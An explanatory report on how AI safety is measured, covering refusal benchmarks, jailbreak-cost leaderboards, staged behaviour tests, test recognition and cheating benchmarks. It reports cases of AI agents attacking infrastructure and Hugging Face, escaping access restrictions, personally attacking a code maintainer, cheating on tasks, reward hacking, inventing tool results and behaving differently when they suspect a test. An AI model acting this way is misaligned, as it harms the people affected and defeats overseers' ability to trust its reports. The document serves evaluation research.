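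The incident is weaker evidence about what one agent could do. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone, partly because some agents gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the others. AISI's range measures independent attempts, so it may understate what many agents can achieve together, but its lack of defenders makes it too easy. One incident is not enough to tell which of these errors is larger.

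RAND had seen a simpler version of the same effect when one model used another model's progress in an attack, which saved time and money. Evaluators who reset the target after each run would miss this.

One company is also a small sample of defended systems. The agents got in partly with login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. A bank or a power company might be easier or harder to enter, and the incident does not show how often agents would succeed against either.

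### How often it would happen in ordinary use

The number of agents that joined the attack does not show how often agents would do so in ordinary use. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were a small share. But among 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The attackers' decisions were not independent, so the episode is closer to one event than to 700. The agents also had unusually large computing budgets, and many had tasks that nobody could complete.

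After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can reduce this rate more than 100-fold. The number of remaining incidents also depends on the starting rate. If 1 run in 100 went wrong without these safeguards, a 100-fold reduction would lower the rate to 1 in 10,000, and a million runs would still produce about 100 incidents. By Kaur's calculation, confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 independent runs without an incident.

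Tests run without filters against misuse are also a poor guide to what a model does in a product. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on, the filters stopped the agent before it took any action in 88.2% of cases, and the agent made no progress towards an attack in the rest.

There is some reason to expect milder versions of this behaviour in everyday work. On 8 May, during training, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open. According to OpenAI, it tried and failed to break through the restrictions on its internet access. Office workers often hand over tasks with missing files or broken links, so the same trigger can arise outside hacking tests. But training lacked the full set of product safeguards, and one case is little evidence of how often this happens. METR's terms of reference excluded whether the July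 behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

### OpenAI's decisions from High to Critical

OpenAI raised its rating of its models' cyber risk twice in 2026. In February, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, its first release at that level. On 7 August, it said it "cannot rule out" that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model.

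The February and August decisions required only that the evidence be inconclusive. GPT-5.3-Codex never finished The Last Ones in AISI's five runs with the full token budget. That doesn't rule out High, because the models AISI tested kept improving as their token budgets increased. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that models in Astra's class "may have cyber-critical capabilities", but it cited no test score for that judgement.

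The September decision is a stronger claim, because the Critical threshold covers both finding and exploiting flaws in well-protected systems. GPT-6 Astra's published scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym could not establish that claim on their own. ExploitBench is saturated, and ExploitGym provides the flaw, so the model doesn't have to find one. The standard version of ExploitGym also runs with the usual defences off.

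The July incident comes closer to the definition, but Astra did not lead the attack. On 19 July, agents running another internal model gained administrator access to OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI describes the incident and Astra's abilities as separate reasons for its stricter safeguards. The incident still made it harder to argue that Astra lacked such abilities, because a related model had just shown some of them on a real network.

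A direct test of the Critical definition would be hard to run safely. It would require well-defended systems and a model without its usual safeguards, and the evaluators would have to contain a model they suspected could escape.

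## Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests

Once a company concludes that a model has dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, releasing it safely depends on safeguards. One safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, and refusal benchmarks test how well that training worked. There was no agreed way to test this when Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) observed that the best-known capability tests were fairly standardised but safety evaluations largely were not.

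### From a list of requests to a failure rate

A refusal benchmark is a list of harmful requests. The model replies to each one, a judge decides whether the reply is harmful, and the benchmark reports the share of replies judged harmful. If 12 of 500 replies are judged harmful, the model's failure rate is 2.4%.

Many later studies use two early lists of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (510). Reusing a list lets researchers compare results across studies, but any flaws in its requests affect every study that uses it. HarmBench also combines very different harms, including copyright infringement, in one overall rate.

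The simplest way to check for a refusal is to have a program search the reply for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but this would wrongly pass a reply that apologises and then gives the instructions. Many newer benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that such judges can overlook harmful information, or favour longer replies or models from their own developer. A judge may also rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even if harmful instructions follow.

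Judging errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's replies are harmful, and the judge misses a tenth of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The measured failure rate would be about 2.9%. If the developer then halved the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only to about 2.4%, a reduction of about 15%.

### Partial answers and harmless requests

A model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a benchmark that tests for this by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. For instance, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of it. Experts wrote more than 1,000 harmful prompts, half of them public, about weapons, political violence and terrorism, and financial and other crime.

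For each harmful prompt, the experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply contains information a criminal could act on. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. The risk score is the average share of questions answered "yes". Another model counts how many of the harmless prompts the tested model refused.

Among the older models on the leaderboard, DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 74.4 and refused 0.5% of harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13.0 but refused 21.1%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 16.0 and refused 7.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts as o3, and its lower risk score may be due to chance because the two scores' margins of error overlap. The harmless prompts all concern sensitive topics, so both models would refuse a much smaller share of ordinary requests.

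Averaging the questions gives credit for partial refusals, but the average can be the same even when the harmful information is distributed differently. With ten prompts of five questions each, one model might answer two prompts in full and refuse the other eight, while another reveals one of the five details in every reply. Both would have a risk score of 20, but only the first would have provided a complete set of instructions.

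### Weighting failures by likelihood and severity

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, including tests of bias and toxicity as well as refusal. The review records which risks each benchmark covers, how it quantifies them, and how it relates its scores to the real world. It classifies each risk by whether people are aware of it and whether they understand it.

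Yu and colleagues coded 210 benchmarks by hand and found that 170 (81%) test only risks and triggers that the designers defined in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of familiar risks, five cover documented problems that safety tests usually ignore, and two look for behaviour nobody had foreseen. Most of the 210 use fixed data (89%), rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates (79%) and test single exchanges (68%). Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those base the distinction on something firmer than the designers' own judgement. Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat the counts as indicative.

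The review proposes judging failures by likelihood and severity, as safety engineers do. Likelihood is the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse, multiplied by how often people make such requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table applies this calculation to Claude 3 Haiku. Two of the results printed in the review don't match its formula, so the table's last column is recalculated from the other two columns.

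| Type of request | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Requests per million in real use | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,014 |

The model refuses sexual requests more reliably than violent ones, but it would fail to refuse about six times as many sexual requests because people make them much more often. This estimate assumes that the benchmark's requests are as hard to refuse as real ones. The method also works better for everyday harms than for rare attacks, which may hardly appear in a sample of ordinary conversations.

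The severity of the harmful replies can matter even more. Suppose a benchmark has 500 requests for insults and 500 for help with weapons. Models A and B each give 20 harmful replies, a failure rate of 2%. Model A fails on 18 insult requests and two weapons requests, while model B fails on two insult requests and 18 weapons requests. Suppose also that, in real use, 1,000 requests in every million ask for insults and ten ask for help with weapons. Per million requests, model A would then give 36 insults and 0.04 harmful weapons replies, while model B would give 4 insults and 0.36 harmful weapons replies.

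| One weapons reply is as bad as | Model A: harm per million requests | Model B: harm per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 insults | 36.4 | 7.6 |
| 100 insults | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 insults | 76 | 364 |

Two models with the same failure rate can still be rated very differently, with either one coming out about five times as harmful as the other, depending on the severity weights. Anyone who uses such weights therefore has to justify them, and there is little agreement on how to do that for catastrophic harms. Copyright harms are easier to weight because courts put a price on them. Yu and colleagues estimate that a model that fails on 0.6% of copyright requests could cost a medium-sized platform around $10,000 a year in expected damages.

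Yu and colleagues also tested current chatbots on mental-health conversations with simulated American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a "good" reply 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's total burden of potential harm was about 14 times Claude's, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT has 59% of the users and Claude 3%. When each burden is divided by the estimated number of conversations, Claude's is about 1.5 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The total would help a regulator decide which product to inspect first, but a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation. Both figures are rough, because they depend on assumed patterns of use and on an AI judge that matched an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items.

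### Safety scores that follow general ability

A model's safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". They combined each model's results on capability benchmarks into one score, then measured how strongly that score correlated with safety benchmark results across models. The correlation was strong for many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement.

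When the correlation is high, a developer could raise the score simply by training a larger model, without any work on safety. The benchmark can still be useful, since a model needs knowledge to avoid repeating a falsehood. Desai and colleagues' results for the bias test BBQ later showed that a benchmark's label doesn't reliably indicate whether it has this problem.

A more capable model can score worse on a refusal test. If the judge counts a reply as harmful only if it would really help a criminal, a weak model can pass because its instructions are wrong. Suppose a weak model complies with 10% of harmful requests but gets the instructions right only 20% of the time, so 2% of its replies are dangerous. A stronger model complies with 4% but gets the instructions right 90% of the time, so 3.6% of its replies are dangerous. The stronger model gives dangerous replies more often even though it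 refuses more requests, so evaluators need to report compliance and the quality of the help separately.

### What a single prompt misses

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives recommendations based on the company's experience of testing models. The paper acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

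One of Anthropic's main criticisms is that refusal is used as a measure of safety. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's example of a person in a suicidal crisis. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal benchmark but fail to support the person or direct them to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that could enable harm. It therefore recommends measuring both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal, as FORTRESS does.

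The other criticism is that most tests stop after one reply. A model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth", Anthropic writes. In its example, a user asks for help with a romance scam through questions that could each look innocent, but the whole conversation shows that the user intends to exploit vulnerable people. Anthropic instead has one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

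That rule makes long conversations much harder to pass. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail about 10% of five-reply conversations and 18% of ten-reply ones. Evaluators can therefore compare failure rates only between tests with conversations of similar length. A simulated user also behaves differently in each run, which is more realistic than a fixed script but makes results harder to reproduce.

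Longer conversations weaken some models' refusals more than others', so a model's single-prompt score can't be converted into a conversation score. The security vendor Cisco attacked a group of models with single prompts and succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model. In longer conversations with the same models, it succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time. The models also ranked in a different order, so a company looking for the safest one could make a different choice after testing conversations.

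By early 2026, Anthropic was using more than a single list of requests. The contents page of one of its system cards from that time shows separate tests for harmful single requests, harmless single requests, harder versions of each, and conversations.

### How much it costs to defeat a safeguard

Ordinary refusal benchmarks test how a model handles direct requests, but a determined attacker will look for a jailbreak, a way around the refusal. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, the industry consortium behind AILuminate, a widely used set of graded safety tests. Its main measure, the "Resilience Gap", is how far a model's safety score falls when users attempt jailbreaks. Readers need the starting score as well as the gap to compare models, because a model that falls from 98 to 90 has a larger gap than one that falls from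 80 to 78 but is still safer under attack.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measures safeguards in dollars. Its July 2026 post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a test of four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. It ran 1,500 attacks against each model, all combinations of publicly documented techniques.

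| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; above $14,000 |

The cost for the strongest models was more than 100 times that for Grok 4.5 and at least 50 times that for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fixed list of direct requests could miss this difference. Two models might each refuse 99% of the list, one because it has several independent safeguards that would all have to fail at once, and the other because it recognises the usual wording. The difference would appear only when someone spent money on finding another wording.

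The null results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are informative because the same search broke the other two models hundreds of times. Kaur's objection to many attack tests, that nobody has shown they would break an unsafe model, therefore applies less here. But the $14,000 figure is not a firm lower limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak. If the average cost were $5,000 and attempts succeeded at random, a $14,000 search would still find nothing about 6% of the time. Attackers with unpublished techniques might also spend far less. FAR.AI did not measure how useful the harmful replies would be, so a cheap jailbreak doesn't show that the attacker would get working instructions.

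The lowest cost on the leaderboard matters most to the public, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. Getting past Grok 4.5's safeguards in its weakest area cost only $24. Strong safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI do little to stop an attacker if Grok can give equally good help.

### What benchmark developers think their tests are for

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia, about how others use the benchmarks. They held the interviews between November 2025 and January 2026 and presented the results at a research workshop later in 2026. The participants came mainly from the researchers' own professional networks and worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. Interviews with so small and selective a group can't show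 how common a practice is, and they may not reflect the views of people who test models for risks involving weapons or hacking.

The participants said that safety benchmarks should measure progress, allow comparisons between companies and help outsiders hold developers to account. Those in industry didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' systems. They relied on constantly changing internal tests that drew on users' conversations and feedback, and on deliberate attacks. One participant thought companies often use safety benchmarks for publicity, and another worried that the scores give developers a false sense of safety.

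Participants disagreed about what to do when human raters cannot agree on whether a reply is harmful. The developer working on mental health found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree, so he ran repeated rounds of training and rating to bring them closer. Another participant thought some of the disagreement was real, because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes, and wanted benchmarks to record the range of views. The choice affects the failure rate, because a reply that half the raters consider harmful has to count as a pass, a failure or something in between.

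All five knew that benchmarks go out of date. One said that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it, because developers will soon train models on it. He gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date and was the only one who regularly updated his benchmark. Another had planned to maintain his but lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it.

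## Staged behaviour tests that models recognise as tests

An agent that edits code or manages email can do harm that no refusal benchmark would catch, because its user may never ask for anything harmful. To find out what a model tends to do in such work, developers stage scenarios with simulated people and software, then have a judge, usually another language model, assess what the tested model did.

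OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in simulated scenarios in 2025. Both companies stressed that the tests were artificial and did not accurately reflect behaviour in commercial products, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on at least 14 models from six developers, looking for serious misbehaviour. It also describes a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code change, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Some of the behaviour these tests look for therefore does occur in real use, though one case doesn't show how often.

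### How Petri stages a test

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, automates most of this work. One model, the auditor, runs the scenario for the model under test, the target. A third model acts as judge. A test goes as follows:

1. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction, for example to put the target in charge of a company's accounts and let it find signs of fraud.
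2. The auditor plans the scenario, writes the target's instructions and invents its tools, such as a file search and an email program.
3. The auditor plays the user. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so no real email leaves the simulation.
4. After each reply, the auditor decides what to do next. It can apply more pressure, add evidence, or return to an earlier point and try something else.
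5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception, flattery and power-seeking. Researchers then read the most worrying transcripts.

Anthropic's first study with Petri used 111 seeds on 14 models, and the judge scored each transcript on 36 qualities.

Petri's auditor adapts, so it can find failures that a fixed list misses. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in a test that Anthropic reported in its system card. But in a Petri conversation that presented the work as training, the model wrote about 600 lines of working code for attacking industrial control systems.

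The same flexibility makes it hard to convert Petri's results into a rate for ordinary use. If a target misbehaves in 5% of independent attempts at a scenario, an auditor that tries ten variations has a 40% chance of seeing it at least once. Scenarios can also prompt behaviour by resembling a familiar story. In Anthropic's study, some models reported their employer for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the sea.

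### One suite, two branches

A scenario can have a realistic subject and still be easy to recognise as a test. Companies do commit fraud, but in a staged version every document may bear on the fraud, and the first search may turn up the incriminating email. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a suite that it always recognises does not measure how it behaves the rest of the time.

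The table shows three invented models. All three misbehave 1% of the time when they classify the situation as a test. When they classify it as real, model A still misbehaves 1% of the time, model B 10% and model C 50%.

| Share of situations the model takes for tests | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite, 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Suite, 90% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| More realistic suite, 50% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 25.5% |
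| Real use, 5% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 47.6% |

In the first row, a safe model and one that misbehaves in nearly half of real situations get the same score on the suite. In the second row, model B's misbehaviour rate on the suite is about a fifth of its rate in real use.

An evaluator might keep only the runs in which the model never mentions a test, to measure how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. That works only if models always say when they suspect a test. Suppose model B recognises 90% of scenarios as tests but says so in only half of those. It would misbehave in 2.6% of the runs without a mention, still far below the 10% that the evaluator wants to measure.

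### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real item, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. Those models are now old. The researchers also asked them directly, so the study doesn't show how often they would have noticed unprompted or whether noticing would have changed their behaviour.

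In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence that models' awareness of being tested can change their behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes training o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a restriction. Across a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

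Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same month, describes a more direct method. In about 13% of transcripts from automated audits, the model had said it suspected a test. Researchers found patterns in its internal activity associated with that suspicion, suppressed them and ran the tests again. Some misbehaviour became more frequent. Such an increase can mean that the model had been behaving better because it suspected a test, or that suppressing the patterns had damaged it in other ways. Comparing the results with those from unrelated changes of similar strength to its internal activity helps to separate these explanations. Unchanged behaviour would be reassuring only if the intervention had removed the suspicion, including any that the model didn't voice.

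Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card appeared in February 2026, and found no flagrant new misbehaviour. But the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic relied on other evidence when it released the model. The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Replaying real users' conversations is another way to remove the clues of a staged scenario.

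### When recognition doesn't improve behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would otherwise, like model A in the table. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference in behaviour on *CheatBench*, a benchmark that gives agents difficult assignments and plants opportunities to cheat. Agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action.

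These figures are evidence against the idea that a model which suspects a test will reliably behave well, but they don't show that suspicion has no effect. An agent that never finds the planted shortcut can't suspect it or use it. Suppose 70 of 100 agents find the shortcut. Of these, 30 voice suspicion and 75% of them cheat, while the other 40 suspect nothing and 95% of them cheat. The 30 agents that never found the shortcut also voice no suspicion, so the cheating rate among all 70 agents that voice none is only 54%. The suspicious agents would appear to cheat more, even though suspicion had made cheating less likely.

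Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 knew they were taking ExploitGym, and many were trying to learn how its scorer worked. The effect depends on what an agent thinks is being tested. It may cheat to get a better score if it thinks the test is of ability, but has a reason not to if it thinks the test is of honesty. Many CheatBench prompts openly describe an assessment of the agent's skill, so only the test of honesty is hidden.

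### Questionnaire answers and agents' actions

Some behaviour tests describe a situation in a few sentences instead of staging it, and ask the model what it would do, often with a fixed list of answers. One item in TrustLLM, a widely cited example, casts the model as a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something potentially lethal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such tests lack construct validity as measures of how safe a model is in use. Their argument has three premises:

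1. The answers can show that a model is safe in use only if they predict what it does as an agent inside a scaffold.
2. They can do so only if behaviour in the situations tested also predicts behaviour in other real situations.
3. There are strong reasons to doubt that answers predict what agents do, and little evidence that they do.

Only the third premise is in dispute. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support it with four differences between answering a question and acting as an agent. An agent has to pick out what matters from a large stream of information, and it builds its own plan from small actions instead of choosing from a list. It also responds to the results of its actions, and its scaffold affects how it reasons and what it remembers.

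They illustrate the first difference with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model is told that it could secretly copy itself and asked whether it would. A deployed agent would instead see one cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and office jokes. Nobody would point out that the upgrade meant the agent's replacement, or suggest making a copy.

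They also cite experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Some of their other evidence is less direct. For example, they point out that tools and planning software make models more capable, but this doesn't show that questionnaires fail to predict what those models choose to do.

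The best defence of these questionnaires is that a test doesn't have to resemble behaviour to predict it. Psychologists use short questionnaires to measure extraversion, and these are valid if people who score high also act in more extraverted ways. If three models chose harmful answers 2%, 5% and 10% of the time and misbehaved as agents 20%, 35% and 60% of the time, the questionnaire would greatly underestimate misbehaviour but still rank the models correctly. Researchers could check whether the rankings match by giving many models both kinds of test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that it is still an empirical question whether the answers generalise to agents.

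The reply works better for comparing models than for deciding whether to release one, because a release decision depends on how often the agent will misbehave. Even a good correlation might not hold for scaffolds that other companies build later. Petri avoids some of the objections because its targets use simulated tools and respond to what happens. But the auditor still writes everything the target sees, and a scenario written for a test tends to leave out the irrelevant material found in a real office.

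### How CheatBench counts cheating

CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, covers ten categories, including mathematics, office work, coding and board games. All but one have three parts: an assignment that implies honest work, a clue leading to a shortcut, and a defined act that counts as cheating. In one, the agent competes to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file of coordinates. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does. The exception is a test of sycophancy, which measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's views or interests. The overall score is the average of the ten categories.

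Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that in the first published results, from September, the model that cheated least, GPT-6 Astra, did so 48.2% of the time. Phan and colleagues later reported rates of 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 47% for GPT-6 Astra.

In several categories, honest work cannot succeed. The checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces, and every valid entry in the drawing competition stays in sixth place. The agents aren't told this, so the benchmark often measures what they do after failing repeatedly with a shortcut available. If 5% of an agent's real assignments put it in that situation, cheating on 47% of those would affect about 2.4% of all its assignments. Phan and colleagues note that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

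Small changes in wording had large effects. The researchers added one of two reminders to the prompts for four agents:

| Prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| With a reminder to do its own work | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| With a reminder not to cheat | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

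With the original prompt, Muse Spark cheated less than GPT-6 Astra. With either reminder, it cheated at least five times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A reminder may help by making the user's wishes clear or by suggesting that someone is checking. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations. A business may not mind which is right, as long as the effect lasts in daily use. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's developers, recommends such instructions in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, but warns that imprecise wording can have unintended consequences and that smarter models may find ways around the restrictions.

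An agent also needs some skill to find a shortcut. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models. They also cheated less often when they did find one, so lack of skill doesn't fully explain their lower rate of cheating.

### Two measures of cheating, two rankings

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks that includes a test of "reward hacking". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The test counts three behaviours as reward hacking: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

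Three models appear in both sets of results under the same name and version. The Gray Swan figures are those reported by iAfrica.

| Model | CheatBench | Rank among the three | Gray Swan | Rank among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 1 | 4.1% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 2 | 62.8% | 3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 3 | 50.9% | 2 |

Opus 5.5 cheats far less than the other two models in both tests, but the tests rank those two in opposite orders. On CheatBench, the gap between Gemini and Grok is less than three percentage points and comes mainly from office work and coding. Changing the agent software (the scaffold) can by itself reverse a gap of that size. When Phan and colleagues ran each agent in its developer's own scaffold, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 81.8% across nine categories and Grok 4.6, the version before 4.7, averaged 86.4%. In a common scaffold, Gemini rose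 to 91.6% and Grok to 86.9%. If Gray Swan also used a common scaffold, that alone might explain why the two tests rank Gemini and Grok differently.

The tests also cover different behaviour. Most of CheatBench's shortcuts lead to someone else's answer or a hidden scoring guide, while the agent in Gray Swan's storage example had no answer to copy and did damage by being careless about another team's work. A model could be prone to either behaviour without the other, so the two rates could differ even if both tests are sound.

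OpenAI's models do much better in Gray Swan's test than on CheatBench, where GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate was about four times that of Opus 5.5. In Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%, and IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* lists three more OpenAI models before Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. The newer version of Astra may cheat less. But the older version's rate fell from 47.4% to 4.2% when it was instructed in a single sentence to do its own work, so Gray Swan's scenarios would favour Astra if they state their rules more explicitly than CheatBench does.

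Chance could also explain Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's test. If each scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and the two rates would correspond to about one and about five runs with cheating. If the models were equally likely to cheat and the runs were independent, a gap at least that large would occur about a fifth of the time.

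## Predicting failure rates from real conversations

Staged scenarios can show that a model will cheat or deceive in some situations, but not how often it will do so with real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to forecast those rates. In the method, called Deployment Simulation, an unreleased model answers messages that people have already sent to an older one. OpenAI then compares the forecasts with what happened after release, a check that has been done for few other safety tests.

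### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply. It sees the whole conversation up to that point, including the older model's replies.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
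4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the two rates.

A random sample of conversations has roughly the same mix of tasks as recent use, whereas an ordinary suite has whatever mix its designers chose. Sampling therefore removes most of the mix effect without reweighting. The forecast can still be wrong if people use the new model differently, or if the replay differs from the live product.

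The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

OpenAI made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, then replaced them on 20 April, after the model's release, because it had made the replays more realistic. The team did not look at the real rates until the next day.

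Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts in system cards and launch decisions. The other method assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

### Better at direction than at exact rates

When the real rate of a harmful-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times out of 13 (92%), compared with 7 out of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. With smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation was correct 20 times out of 27 and Challenging Prompts 16 out of 27.

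Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the test was saturated and predicted no change each time. Yet the real rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Without the three extremism comparisons, the scores would be 9 and 7 out of 10, a much smaller gap.

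The forecasts of exact rates were uneven. The table gives some of those for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
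| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as if it had run a search. This behaviour became three times as common as it had been in GPT-5.2, although the forecast had implied a sharp drop. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

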